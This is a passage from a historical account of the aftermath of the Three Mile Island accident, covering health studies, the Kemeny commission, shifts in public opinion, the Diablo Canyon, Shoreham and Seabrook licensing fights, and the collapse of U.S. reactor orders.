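Congress soon obtained the tapes of the commissioners' closed meetings during the crisis, and a House committee chairman's staff gave the transcripts to reporters. Readers learned that on Saturday, after a bad press conference, Hendrie had asked which amendment guaranteed freedom of the press and said he was against it. He was plainly joking, but several news stories left that out. Walker thinks the press caricatured the commissioners, who had been trying to be honest without spreading rumors. The transcripts were still damaging, because they showed how little the commissioners had known.

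### Doses and later health studies

The accident released up to 13 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of noble gases such as krypton and xenon, which disperse and do not build up in the body. It released less than 20 curies of the far more dangerous iodine-131, out of an estimated 64 million in the core. Most of the iodine had dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces inside the building, to a far greater extent than experts had expected.

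In May 1979 a team from three federal agencies estimated that nobody off the site had received as much as 100 millirems, a fifth of the yearly dose the AEC had once allowed for a member of the public. The team expected about one additional fatal cancer among everyone living within fifty miles, and about two cases of harm in total, counting nonfatal cancers and genetic damage.

A weakness of the estimates was that the company had only 20 radiation meters around the plant when the accident began, and the NRC did not add its 37 until the fourth day. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist with a Pennsylvania group that had long opposed the plant, told Congress that hundreds or even thousands might die. He argued that still air had carried the radiation over the nearby meters and that the largest doses fell more than fifteen miles away. NRC officials answered that survey aircraft had followed the gas and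 recorded levels that fell with distance. A local congressman had gone out with a measuring team and found nothing to support Kepford's theory, but he agreed that there had been too few meters.

Later researchers mostly confirmed the low estimate. In 1980 state and federal health officials found no rise in infant or fetal deaths within ten miles of the plant. A Columbia University team led by Maureen Hatch, which included Jan Beyea, a prominent critic of nuclear power, studied hospital records from 1975 to 1985. The team found a small rise in cancers in 1982 that did not match the pattern of radiation, and suggested that stress might explain it.

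Steve Wing and three colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalyzed the same data in 1997 and concluded that the accident had raised rates of leukemia and lung cancer, and that the releases must have been larger than reported. Hatch's team called their article "tendentious and unbalanced". In the longest study, Evelyn Talbott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh followed 32,135 people who lived within five miles of the plant. They reported in 2002 that the group had about as many cancer deaths through 1998 as expected. They found a slight excess among people who may have received higher doses, but it could well be chance, since they made more than twenty comparisons.

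No study of this kind could detect one or two additional deaths, so the finding of no measurable effect is consistent with the federal estimate but doesn't prove it. The studies are much better evidence against a large toll near the plant. They can't directly test Kepford's claim about people farther away, but it would be strange for a cloud to do serious harm at twenty miles and almost none at five.

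### The Kemeny commission

Carter appointed a commission two weeks after the accident and deliberately left out anyone with strong views on nuclear power. John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College, chaired it. The commission took more than 150 depositions and released its report at the end of October 1979.

The commissioners concluded that, "except for human failures", the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident a minor incident. They blamed the operators only in part, because the training was shallow, the control room had alarms that nobody could tell apart, and neither the company nor the NRC had passed on the lessons available from Davis-Besse. They traced all this to a "mindset" in which everyone worried about the safety of the equipment and neglected the people running it.

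The Kemeny Commission was just as critical of the NRC, which it thought had kept some of the AEC's habit of promoting the industry and could not, as it then stood, guarantee an acceptable level of safety. Intervenors had been making much the same criticisms for a decade, and now a panel chosen for its neutrality agreed with them. A separate inquiry, funded by the NRC and led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, found the agency "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all".

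The commissioners accepted the low estimates of the accident's health effects. They also judged that the containment and the rock below it would probably have held even if the core had melted, not knowing that much of it already had.

Opponents most wanted a halt to new construction permits. The commission considered one, but the proposal narrowly missed a majority, and Ralph Nader dismissed the report as having "no teeth". Carter's staff worried that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown of California would use the issue against him in the 1980 election. In December Carter called nuclear power a "last resort" but said the country could not afford to abandon it. The NRC had already suspended licensing while it worked out its own reforms, and Carter asked it to finish within six months.

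### What happened to public opinion

Polls only partly support the common description of the accident as the moment when Americans turned against nuclear power. The results depend on whether the question was about new plants, a plant nearby or the plants already running.

Support for new plants had been broad before the accident, but not very strong. In August 1975 Harris, a polling company, found 63 percent in favor of more plants and 19 percent against, but a Gallup poll the next June found that 40 percent wanted existing plants to cut back until they met stricter safety rules. Five months after Californians rejected Proposition 15, voters in six other states turned down restrictions by clear margins. Then in 1978, 63 percent of Montana's voters approved tight limits on nuclear plants, although the state had none.

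The table shows poll responses on building more nuclear plants in the country. Harris asked whether people favored or opposed "the building of more nuclear power plants in the United States". The New York Times and CBS asked, "Would you approve or disapprove of building more nuclear power plants?" Cambridge Reports asked a question very similar to Harris's.

| Date | Pollster | For (%) | Against (%) |
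|---|---|---|---|
| August 1975 | Harris | 63 | 19 |
| 1976 | Cambridge | 48 | 31 |
| July 1977 | New York Times–CBS | 69 | 21 |
| October 1978 | Harris | 57 | 31 |
| Just before the accident | Cambridge | 53 | 29 |
| April 4–5, 1979 | Harris | 52 | 42 |
| April 5, 1979 | New York Times–CBS | 46 | 41 |
| 1985 | Cambridge | not given | about 60 |

The New York Times–CBS polls show a 23-point drop in support for new plants, the largest in the available polling, but they were taken almost two years apart. Harris polls taken only six months apart found that support fell by 5 points and opposition rose by 11. In both pollsters' April polls, more people still favored new plants than opposed them.

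Support for nuclear power then partly recovered. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, published by Resources for the Future, reviews more than forty polls from the ten months after the accident. In Harris polls, supporters led by 26 points in October 1978. Their lead fell to one point at one stage in spring 1979 and was back to 19 by August. Opponents briefly led twice around the time of the Kemeny report, but in January 1980 supporters were ahead by 12 points, roughly half their lead before the accident.

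Opinion about a nearby plant followed a different pattern. In 1956, 69 percent of those polled had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. In July 1977 the New York Times and CBS asked, "Would you approve or disapprove of building a nuclear power plant in your community?", and 55 percent approved while 33 percent disapproved. In April 1979, after the accident, only 38 percent approved and 56 percent disapproved. But most people already opposed a local plant before the accident, since Harris had found 56 percent opposed and 35 percent in favor in October 1978. The book *Public opinion and nuclear energy* dates the start of this decline to the early 1970s, though it also reports a sharp fall after the accident, which Harris's numbers don't support.

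Most people opposed closing the plants that were already running. In the week after the crisis, Gallup found 65 percent against closing them all. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's poll archive, cites a 1979 Cambridge survey with 23 percent for closing them and 60 percent against. The movement's most committed members demanded that every plant be shut permanently and no more be built, but no more than about a fifth of the public agreed in any of the polls that Resources reviewed.

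More surprisingly, the accident hardly changed how safe people thought the plants were. Harris asked people to rate the plants as "very safe", "somewhat safe" or "not so safe". The week after the accident, 30 percent chose "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October. The share choosing "very safe" fell by 5 points, and more people chose "somewhat safe". Resources suggests that each side saw what it expected. Optimists noted that nobody had been hurt, and pessimists thought the country had been lucky.

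Many of these opinions were not firm. About a third of people said they had not made up their minds when a pollster offered them that answer. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. At least two thirds supported a temporary halt until the safety questions were answered, but only about a quarter objected to more licenses if the government insisted on better standards, so campaigners on either side could cite a majority.

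A lasting majority against building more nuclear plants formed two to six years after the Three Mile Island accident. *Public opinion and nuclear energy* finds supporters still 5 to 10 points ahead in mid-1981, while The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* reports about 60 percent opposed in 1985. HuffPost's date of 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, is therefore too late. There was no such majority against nuclear power in general, since 54 percent in the same 1985 polling thought that the country should go on using it.

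The pollster Ann Bisconti argues in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021) that support for new plants took three years to fall, and that it fell because the energy crisis had passed and people no longer saw a need for them. Bisconti worked for the industry's information council in the 1980s, and her explanation suits the industry, but the timing fits. In 1979 Americans were worried about fuel shortages after the revolution in Iran, and they repeatedly named energy in polls as the country's most important problem after inflation.

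But the delay does not rule out the accident as a cause. In the same years the public saw the first pictures of the ruined core, a long and expensive cleanup, and a run of canceled plants. Polls that only asked whether people were for or against nuclear power can't separate the effects of these events. It would be too strong to say that the accident had no effect or that it was a turning point. It clearly reduced support for nuclear power at once, which may have made it easier for support to fall further later.

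Reactions abroad also varied. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that opposition rose sharply in Canada and Sweden but barely rose in Japan or West Germany. West Germany had one of the strongest anti-nuclear movements anywhere, so an organized movement was evidently not enough for an American accident to change public opinion.

### The film, the rallies and the groups behind them

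On March 16, 1979, twelve days before the accident, *The China Syndrome* opened in more than six hundred American theaters. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near accident at a California reactor, and Jack Lemmon plays a control room supervisor who discovers bad construction work at the plant and dies trying to expose it. A physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. The movement influenced the script, in which an engineer shares a name with Greg Minor, one of the three engineers who had resigned from General Electric in 1976.

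The film was a hit before the accident and was discussed even more after it. Nobody can say how much it moved opinion, because the April polls surveyed people who had just experienced both the film and the accident. It did give reporters and audiences a ready-made but misleading picture of a meltdown. According to the film, overheated fuel melts through the floor of the plant within minutes and causes a disaster. At Three Mile Island, about half of the core melted but stayed inside its steel vessel.

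The existing groups responded within days. Nader called the accident the beginning of the end of American nuclear power, and Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists demanded Hendrie's removal. On the weekend of April 7–8, opponents held ten demonstrations around the country, and several environmental and anti-nuclear organizations called the official health estimates a "nuclear whitewash". Reporters who wanted a critic who understood reactors could call people who had spent eight years cross-examining the government's experts.

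The rallies grew quickly. On May 6 an estimated 65,000 to 75,000 people attended a rally in Washington, the largest American protest against nuclear power until then. Nader, Fonda and Governor Brown spoke, and Joni Mitchell, Graham Nash and Jackson Browne performed. Browne had also played at the Seabrook rally the summer before, when a turnout of 20,000 was remarkable. In September musicians held a series of benefit concerts at Madison Square Garden, and on September 23 a rally at the southern end of Manhattan drew a crowd usually estimated at nearly 200,000.

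Crowds like these probably could not have gathered so fast without the organizations that had formed around Seabrook and other plants. Those organizations had much less influence on people who stayed at home. In a 1978 poll, 44 percent of people were neutral toward the anti-nuclear movement. Three months after the accident, the neutral share had dropped by 9 points, but support for the movement had risen by only 4. The accident brought out people who already agreed with the movement and led others to oppose it.

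The accident had more effect on opinion near particular reactors. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Attitudes Toward Nuclear Power*, written for Congress, reports a sharp rise in local opposition to the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Around Three Mile Island, anger built slowly. A local poll in early April 1979 found that 69 percent approved of how the government had managed the emergency. By the following March, after the transcripts and the critical reports, 32 percent did.

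That month the NRC held a public meeting in Middletown, near the plant, about a plan to release the radioactive krypton gas trapped in the reactor building. About five hundred people filled a fire hall, and others who could not get in banged on the doors and windows. Some in the audience shouted "liar" and "murderer" at the NRC's staff. Governor Thornburgh asked the Union of Concerned Scientists for a second opinion. Its experts, some of the country's best-known critics of nuclear power, told him that releasing the gas would not harm anyone's health, though it would add to people's stress. Thornburgh then backed the plan, and the operators released the gas that summer without much protest. The critics were useful to the state because local people had stopped believing the NRC.

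Residents kept fighting the restart of the station's other reactor, which was undamaged because it had been shut down for refueling on the day of the accident. A group called People Against Nuclear Energy persuaded a federal appeals court in 1982 that the NRC had to consider the psychological effect of a restart, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later. The company's own misconduct hurt its position. Two supervisors had cheated on their licensing exams, and in 1983 prosecutors charged Metropolitan Edison with falsifying leak tests at the damaged reactor before the accident. The company pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others.

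The NRC approved the restart in May 1985 by four votes to one. The reactor went back into service that October, six and a half years after the accident, and about fifty people came to protest.

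## Diablo Canyon, Shoreham and Seabrook after the accident, 1979–1990

The accident also held up reactors in other states that were nearly ready to run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no operating licenses for eleven months, until February 28, 1980, when it let the Tennessee Valley Authority load fuel and run low-power tests at its Sequoyah plant. In August it gave the North Anna 2 reactor in Virginia the first full-power license since the accident. It licensed more than 40 others over the next nine years, many with little opposition, according to the commission's own short history. The backlog outlasted the pause because the agency kept many of its reviewers on safety work. In 1981 the Environmental Law Reporter counted about 11 nearly complete plants without a license.

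Determined opponents fought Diablo Canyon in California, Shoreham on Long Island, and Seabrook, both in the hearings and at the plant gates. Each plant cost more than $5 billion. Diablo Canyon opened, Shoreham closed without ever selling electricity, and Seabrook opened with one reactor instead of two after its owner went bankrupt.

### The evacuation rule

Before 1979 regulators paid little attention to protecting people outside a plant, because they assumed its safety equipment would make an evacuation unnecessary. In 1978 the NRC's planners had proposed a ten-mile emergency zone around each reactor. After the confusion during the Three Mile Island accident, Congress told the agency in June 1980 to require an emergency plan before licensing a plant, and the agency published its own rule that August. Each utility now had to work with state and local police, firefighters and civil defense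 officials on a plan to evacuate everyone within ten miles.

The rule gave states and counties a new power. A state could already argue in a hearing that a plant was unsafe, but it had to convince a licensing board. Now it could cause the utility serious trouble just by declining to help with the emergency plan. A utility could not easily meet the rule's sixteen planning standards without the police and other local officials, and the NRC had no authority to make them take part.

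People later argued bitterly over whether anyone had meant to give states a veto. Congress had let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) license a plant without an acceptable state or local emergency plan if the utility's own plan gave "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe. But the NRC conceded in 1987 that its 1980 rule had covered this case only in general terms, perhaps because it had expected states to cooperate. The commissioners had also acknowledged in 1980 that a state might keep a reactor from running by doing nothing, and remarked that states already had other ways to do so. Opponents read this as permission. Congress's wording favors the NRC, but the NRC had left states a very effective way to obstruct a plant.

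The emergency planning requirement was an obstacle mainly for plants that had not opened. If a running plant's emergency plan fell short, the owner had four months to fix it before the NRC had to decide whether to act.

### Diablo Canyon

PG&E gave up its Bodega Head site because of an earthquake fault, then began building near another one farther down the coast. In 1963 it announced plans for five reactors on the Nipomo Dunes. The Sierra Club objected to the location, and most of the group agreed that the company should build at Diablo Canyon, near San Luis Obispo, instead. The AEC issued construction permits for two reactors there in 1968 and 1970. The Hosgri fault, about three miles offshore, was discovered in 1969 or 1971, depending on the account. PG&E said it first heard of the fault in October 1972, four years into construction.

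Mothers for Peace, the main intervenor at Diablo Canyon, was a local group formed in 1969 to oppose the Vietnam War. Its *Our History* records that the group entered the licensing case in November 1973 and that three members acted as its lawyers for most of the next three years. The group asked the licensing board to halt construction until the earthquake danger had been studied, and the board refused. When the board heard the issue in a two-and-a-half-month session at the end of 1978, it let two of the group's earthquake consultants submit written papers but not testify. In October 1979 the board ruled that the plant could withstand the fault. The local newspaper reported that two thirds of the decision repeated PG&E's legal arguments almost word for word. Both sides in these cases submitted proposed findings for a board to adopt, so some borrowing was normal, but this much was hard to defend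 to people whose experts had not been allowed to speak.

The Abalone Alliance, formed in May 1977, brought the Clamshell Alliance's tactics of affinity groups and blockades to California. It was named after the thousands of abalone killed during tests of the plant's hot water system. Mothers for Peace joined that June but left three years later because it feared that the Alliance's civil disobedience would endanger its standing as an intervenor. Its members could still get arrested as individuals. The worry may have been excessive, since the lawyers and occupiers at Seabrook had publicly supported each other, but Mothers for Peace had spent seven years on its case and did not want to take the risk.

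Protesters blockaded Diablo Canyon in September 1981, after nearly two years of planning, approaching by road, through the hills and by sea. Police made nearly 1,900 arrests in two weeks, more than at any earlier American protest against nuclear power, though they arrested some people twice. Pacific Standard's *The No Nukes That Turned to Slow Nukes* (2011) puts the total at 1,960. But the organizers had asked people to stay for 30 days, and there were never more than about 2,000 at the site. The Christian Science Monitor's *Diablo Canyon blockade* quotes a PG&E spokesman saying the protesters had "absolutely no effect" on the company's preparations. State and local authorities spent an estimated $1 million on policing. On September 21, during the blockade, the NRC approved a license to test the first reactor at low power.

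That same day an engineer at PG&E noticed something wrong with a set of drawings. The engineer was checking the second reactor's pipes because a 1979 NRC bulletin had told utilities to make sure their earthquake calculations matched what they had built. William Dircks, the NRC's staff director, explained the mistake to the commissioners in *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation*. The two reactor buildings are mirror images of each other in the area concerned. In March 1977 PG&E had given its earthquake consultants drawings of the second building. The consultants did not know about the mirroring and assumed both buildings had the same layout, and PG&E then used their results to design pipe supports for the first. The company had to modify 31 supports.

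PG&E told the NRC about errors at Diablo Canyon on September 27, 1981, the day before the blockade ended. It expected to finish the repairs within weeks, but reviewers kept finding more errors, close to 200 by the end of 1982 by Mothers for Peace's count. On November 19, 1981, the NRC suspended the plant's license, which it had never done to any plant before, according to The Economist's *Nuclear reactor's licence suspended after faults found*. The NRC told Leon Panetta, a California congressman, that it would not have issued the license if it had known about the errors.

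Some of the jailed protesters felt vindicated, but the blockade had nothing to do with the discovery. The intervenors had chosen the right subject in 1978, when they disputed PG&E's quality assurance, the system of checks that should have caught such a mistake. The licensing board found the system acceptable in 1981, and within months the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended the license over failures in quality assurance. The drawings that would have proved the intervenors' case were at PG&E, where nobody had yet noticed the error.

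The suspension lasted until April 1984, when the commissioners voted four to one to restore the license. A few weeks earlier Isa Yin, an engineer on their staff, had told them that quality assurance for the plant's piping had broken down completely. The Abalone Alliance blockaded the gates again that winter and spring, and police arrested 537 people over four months. The first reactor went into commercial operation on May 7, 1985, and the second a year later. PG&E had originally budgeted about $300 million for the plant. The cost had reached $2.3 billion at the time of the big blockade and ended up at $5.52 billion.

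Mothers for Peace went back to court, arguing that the NRC should have held a hearing on how an earthquake would hamper an evacuation. In April 1986 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this by five votes to four. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Didn't Need Diablo Quake Hearing, Court Says* reported that Judge Robert Bork put the chance of an earthquake and a nuclear accident in the same week at about one in 6.5 million over the life of the plant. That figure excluded accidents caused by the earthquake. The opponents had always been more worried about an earthquake that wrecked the reactor, but the NRC had already ruled the plant strong enough to withstand one. The Los Angeles Times' *Law & Regulation* (1991) reported that the NRC confirmed that view in 1991, after a long study it had made a condition of the license.

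Nobody in office used the evacuation rule against Diablo Canyon. The county's supervisors hired the firm that had written PG&E's evacuation plans, and they adopted an emergency plan in September 1982 while opponents heckled them. Governor Brown had joined the licensing case against Diablo Canyon, but he left office a few months later, and his successor, George Deukmejian, wanted the plant to open.

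### From reactors to weapons

After the blockade, a spokesman for the Abalone Alliance said it had raised the issues of Diablo Canyon, nuclear power and nuclear weapons together. By then many activists were more concerned with weapons. In June 1982 a crowd usually put at close to a million gathered in New York to call for disarmament, about five times as many as at the largest rally against reactors.

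The Global Nonviolent Action Database describes 1981 to 1986 as a lull without large protests against nuclear power. That description leaves out both blockades at Diablo Canyon but is broadly right about the rest of the country. There were fewer places to protest because utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978. Most people who kept working against reactors lived near one and could lobby county legislators and governors.

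### Shoreham and Suffolk County

On June 3, 1979, about 18,000 people marched to the Shoreham plant, on the north shore of Long Island. About 500 of them climbed the fence, and police made 571 arrests. The SHAD Alliance, another group modeled on the Clamshell, had organized the march. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), continued building the plant.

Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, did the plant great harm in 1983, when it concluded that it could not safely evacuate the people nearby in an accident and refused to take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo's administration also refused. Long Island is long and narrow, and its traffic is notorious. Supporters of the plant pointed out that federal rules required evacuation planning only within about ten miles of the reactor, not for the whole island. The accident at Three Mile Island had shown why this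 might not be enough, since far more people left than the governor had advised to go. Drivers who fled Long Island without being told to would have used the same few roads as the people closest to the reactor.

LILCO wrote its own plan, and the sociologists Lee Clarke and Charles Perrow later studied what went wrong when the company tested it. They found that the errors were both "normal" and potentially deadly, according to *Nuclear power plant siting decisions*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society.

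In 1986 the NRC ruled that it had to consider LILCO's emergency plan even though the state and the county refused to take part in it. The commissioners reasoned that in a real accident the officials would do their best to protect people and would probably follow LILCO's plan, since it was better than no plan. This reasoning became known as the realism doctrine.

### Seabrook and the rule change

The Public Service Company of New Hampshire finished Seabrook's first reactor in 1986. The plant's ten-mile evacuation planning zone reached into Massachusetts, so the company needed the cooperation of Governor Michael Dukakis. That April a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. American plants had a very different design, but a poll in May found 78 percent of Americans against building more of them. Dukakis decided not to cooperate,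 largely because of Chernobyl. Massachusetts argued that nobody could evacuate the crowded beaches near the plant in an accident. Opponents had made the same point about the beaches in the hearings of the 1970s without stopping the plant, but the evacuation rule made their argument stronger.

Neither plant could open because both governors refused to take part in emergency planning. In February 1987 the NRC considered changing the rule so that it could license a plant on the basis of the utility's own plan. Cuomo, Dukakis and about 20 other elected officials came to object, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Acts to Bypass Local Veto of A-Plants*. Dukakis's spokesman told The Harvard Crimson (*Dukakis to Fight Nuclear Rule*) that licensing a plant without a governor's assurance that he could protect the people near it was "just totally ridiculous". Lawyers for the opponents wrote to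 the NRC that the change was meant only to get Shoreham and Seabrook licensed. The agency replied that the rule was general, but admitted that it currently affected only those two plants.

The proposal drew about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters and 16,300 petition signatures. In August the House voted 261 to 160 against exempting the two plants from the proposed rule, so opponents could not say the agency was defying Congress. The commissioners adopted the rule unanimously in late October, as Education Week's *N.R.C. Acts on Nuclear Plant Evacuations* (1987) reported, and it took effect on December 3.

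Under the new rule, a licensing board would take for granted that officials would do their best in an emergency. It could also presume that they would generally follow the utility's plan unless someone showed otherwise, for instance by offering a workable state plan. Massachusetts, New York, Suffolk County and several opponents' groups sued. In September 1988 the First Circuit ruled against them in *The Commonwealth of Massachusetts, Petitioner, v. United States of America* (1988). Judge Levin Campbell, who had written one of the Seabrook opinions of the 1970s, wrote the opinion. The challengers did not seriously dispute that officials would try to protect the public, but they objected to the idea that officials would follow a plan they had rejected. Campbell thought it was common sense that officials would use the only plan available.

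Campbell was probably right about that, but the protection would have been worse. Police and firefighters who have never practiced a plan will carry it out badly, and the NRC said that no utility plan was likely to protect people as well as one the state had joined. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which evaluated the plans, was reluctant to judge a utility's plan on its own because it would have to guess at too much. Teachers near Seabrook said they would not take part in an evacuation. The NRC answered that a plan had to be adequate rather than ideal, and that Congress had decided this in 1980.

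### How the two disputes ended

In 1989 LILCO agreed with the state never to operate Shoreham, in return for concessions, chiefly higher electric rates. LILCO's customers therefore paid most of the cost of a finished plant that they never used. Estimates of the plant's cost range from just over $5 billion to $6 billion. The reactor had run only in low-power tests, and the NRC withdrew its license in 1991.

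The Public Service Company ran out of money and filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, more than a year after it had finished the first Seabrook reactor, with the plant still earning nothing. Licensing continued. On June 4 and 5, 1989, as the company prepared to test the reactor, protesters climbed the fence on makeshift ladders and police arrested 687 of them. The NRC issued the full operating license in 1990, relying on the new rule, and the reactor began commercial operation that August. The plant cost over $6 billion, almost seven times the original estimate for two reactors, even though the owners had canceled the second. Another utility bought the bankrupt company in 1992.

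### What decided each case

| | Diablo Canyon | Shoreham | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permits | 1968 and 1970 | 1973 | 1976 |
| Most arrests at one protest | About 1,900 (1981) | 571 (1979) | 1,414 (1977) |
| Emergency planning | County adopted a plan in 1982 | County and state refused | Massachusetts refused |
| Final cost | $5.5 billion | $5–6 billion | Over $6 billion |
| Outcome | Two reactors, running from 1985 and 1986 | Closed in 1989 without selling power | One reactor, licensed in 1990 |

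Of the three plants, only Shoreham closed, and it had the fewest arrests. Three cases are too few to show that arrests did harm, but they fit poorly with the idea that large protests directly stopped plants. Terry Lamphier, who was arrested at Diablo Canyon, told Pacific Standard that policymakers had heard the message, citing the decades in which utilities ordered no new plants. But orders had stopped three years before the blockade. Richard Frishman, a lawyer who defended the Diablo Canyon protesters, hoped the protests had added to the political pressure but did not believe they had directly affected policy.

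Protest may have mattered more by changing what politicians were willing to do. Joan Aron's book on Shoreham concludes that the plant failed because of intense public opposition, in which Cuomo played a key part, and that the NRC's slow licensing was largely irrelevant. In her account, people on Long Island distrusted LILCO, whose management they thought incompetent, and ignored the NRC's findings that the plant was safe. That explains why a county and a governor would refuse to cooperate, but not why their refusal worked, since Dukakis also refused and Seabrook still opened.

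The legal veto can't explain it either. LILCO settled in 1989, after the NRC had changed the rule and a court had upheld the change, when the company's legal position was stronger than it had been for years. If it had held out, it might well have received a full-power license, as Seabrook did the next year. But the refusal had already kept the finished plant from earning anything for several years.

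Shoreham probably closed while Seabrook opened because New York regulated LILCO's rates. The state opposed the plant and could decide how much of its cost the company would recover, so it could offer LILCO terms for closing it. Massachusetts had no such power over the Public Service Company, which answered to regulators in New Hampshire, where the state government helped write Seabrook's emergency plan. Massachusetts could delay the plant but had little to offer in exchange for closing it. The Public Service Company was also bankrupt, with $6 billion already spent, and running the reactor was the best way to get any of the money back. The Clamshell Alliance had warned in the 1970s that this would happen.

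PG&E was a much larger company and survived the repairs and the delay. In 1988 it reached a settlement with California's utility regulators that tied its income from Diablo Canyon to the plant's performance. Mothers for Peace, which the negotiators had left out of the talks, objected that this would tempt the company to put output before safety. The settlement also created an independent committee to monitor the plant's safety. Mothers for Peace thought the committee was a sham, but members of the group came to testify at its first meeting in May 1990.

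## Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

By the time Seabrook opened in 1990, no American utility had ordered a reactor for twelve years. The dates of the orders are evidence against some versions of the explanation that people on both sides of the nuclear debate often give, which is that the anti-nuclear movement or the accident at Three Mile Island stopped utilities from ordering reactors.

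### Orders and cancellations by year

The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The agency collects energy statistics for the federal government.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Full-power licenses issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
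| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 1981–1990 | 0 | 47 | 47 |

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, the most in any year, and only four in 1975. They ordered nine more over the next three years and none after 1978. American buyers canceled 124 of the 259 reactors they ever ordered, and 53 of those cancellations came before 1979. No plant ordered after 1974 was ever finished, as the physicist Bernard Cohen predicted in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990). Buyers had effectively left the market more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

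The industry still seemed to be growing, because utilities were finishing reactors they had ordered earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued 49 full-power licenses from 1980 to 1990, and nuclear output roughly doubled, from 276 billion kilowatt-hours in 1978 to 577 billion in 1990.

The Clamshell Alliance held its first occupation in August 1976, when orders had already been close to zero for more than a year. Mass protest therefore can't have caused the collapse in orders, although it could have discouraged utilities from coming back. The hearings and lawsuits began early enough to have contributed. But utilities ordered 80 reactors in 1972 and 1973, more than in any other two years, even though they could see how much trouble intervenors caused. The Calvert Cliffs ruling had recently brought licensing to a standstill, and the emergency cooling hearings were under way.

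### Slower demand and expensive money

In late 1973 Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, energy prices jumped, and Americans began using less electricity than utilities had forecast. Total U.S. electricity generation grew by about a fifth from 1970 to 1973, then took five or six years to grow by another fifth, and was about the same in 1982 as in 1979. These totals are calculated from the Energy Information Administration's figures for nuclear output and its share of generation.

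Demand forecasts mattered more for reactors than for other plants because a reactor took ten to twelve years to plan and build. A utility that ordered one in 1973 had to predict demand in about 1984. Linda Cohen, who published a study of licensing delays in 1979, thought that estimating demand that far ahead had become virtually impossible. Utilities also had plenty of capacity on the way. At the end of November 1978, 70 reactors were running, 90 were under construction and 34 were in review for a construction permit. A utility with flat sales and two unfinished reactors had little reason to order a third, regardless of the protests.

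Those counts come from *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Ehrlich compared utilities' target dates with the dates they actually met, using reactors that received construction permits between July 1975 and the end of 1977 and reactors then being built. The longest delays came from unexpectedly weak demand and trouble raising money, which together delayed each reactor by more than a year on average. Safety and environmental questions at the NRC typically added about six months, though the delay ranged from nothing to two years. Public participation added about six months.

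Ehrlich concluded that licensing reform could do nothing about roughly two-thirds of the delay. He also thought that utilities' financial trouble came mostly from a general shortage of capital rather than from uncertainty about the NRC. His study appeared in the month of the Three Mile Island accident, so it doesn't cover the period of stricter regulation that followed, but it does cover the years in which utilities stopped ordering reactors.

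Others divided the time differently. In 1978, when Congress was considering a bill to speed up licensing, the conservative Heritage Foundation blamed regulation for the "overwhelming majority" of a lead time of 12 to 15 years (*Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act*). The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, put the total at 10 to 12 years, with four for licensing and more than six for construction (*The Department of Energy's Nuclear Powerplant Siting and Licensing Bill*, 1978). The auditors had less reason to exaggerate, but even by their estimate licensing took a long time.

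High inflation and interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than coal plants, because much of the cost of coal power is fuel, which a utility buys as the plant runs. At 15 percent interest, a dollar spent at the start of a twelve-year project costs more than five dollars by the end. Bernard Cohen reports estimates that inflation and interest multiplied the bill for labor and materials by 1.17 for a plant begun in 1967 and by 3.2 for one begun in 1980.

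Weak demand could also make opponents' job easier, because regulators might not think a new plant was needed. Wisconsin's regulators refused to certify the Tyrone 2 reactor, and Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* gives both slow demand growth and public opposition as reasons. The company lost $103 million.

### Bernard Cohen's case against the regulators

Bernard Cohen thought regulation, driven by public fear, had killed the industry. He noted that several large plants finished in the early 1970s cost about $170 million each, while plants of the same size finished in 1983 cost $1.7 billion on average. Consumer prices rose by a factor of 2.2 over that decade, so the real cost rose by a factor of about 4.5.

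Opponents blamed the rising costs on bad management. Cohen replied that the same companies had managed well a few years earlier. Commonwealth Edison, Chicago's utility, finished its Dresden plants in 1970–71 for $146 per kilowatt of capacity and its Byron and Braidwood plants in 1985–87 for $1,880. Costs at Duke Power, widely considered one of the country's best builders, rose from $181 to $1,703.

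Cohen blamed what the industry called "ratcheting", because the rules tightened but never loosened. According to a study he cites, new requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent. The time from the start of a project to operating tests grew from 58 months in 1967 to 124 in 1980. Cohen estimated that the longer schedule doubled the cost of a plant and that the additional labor and materials doubled it again, so ratcheting "quadrupled the cost" of nuclear power, not counting inflation.

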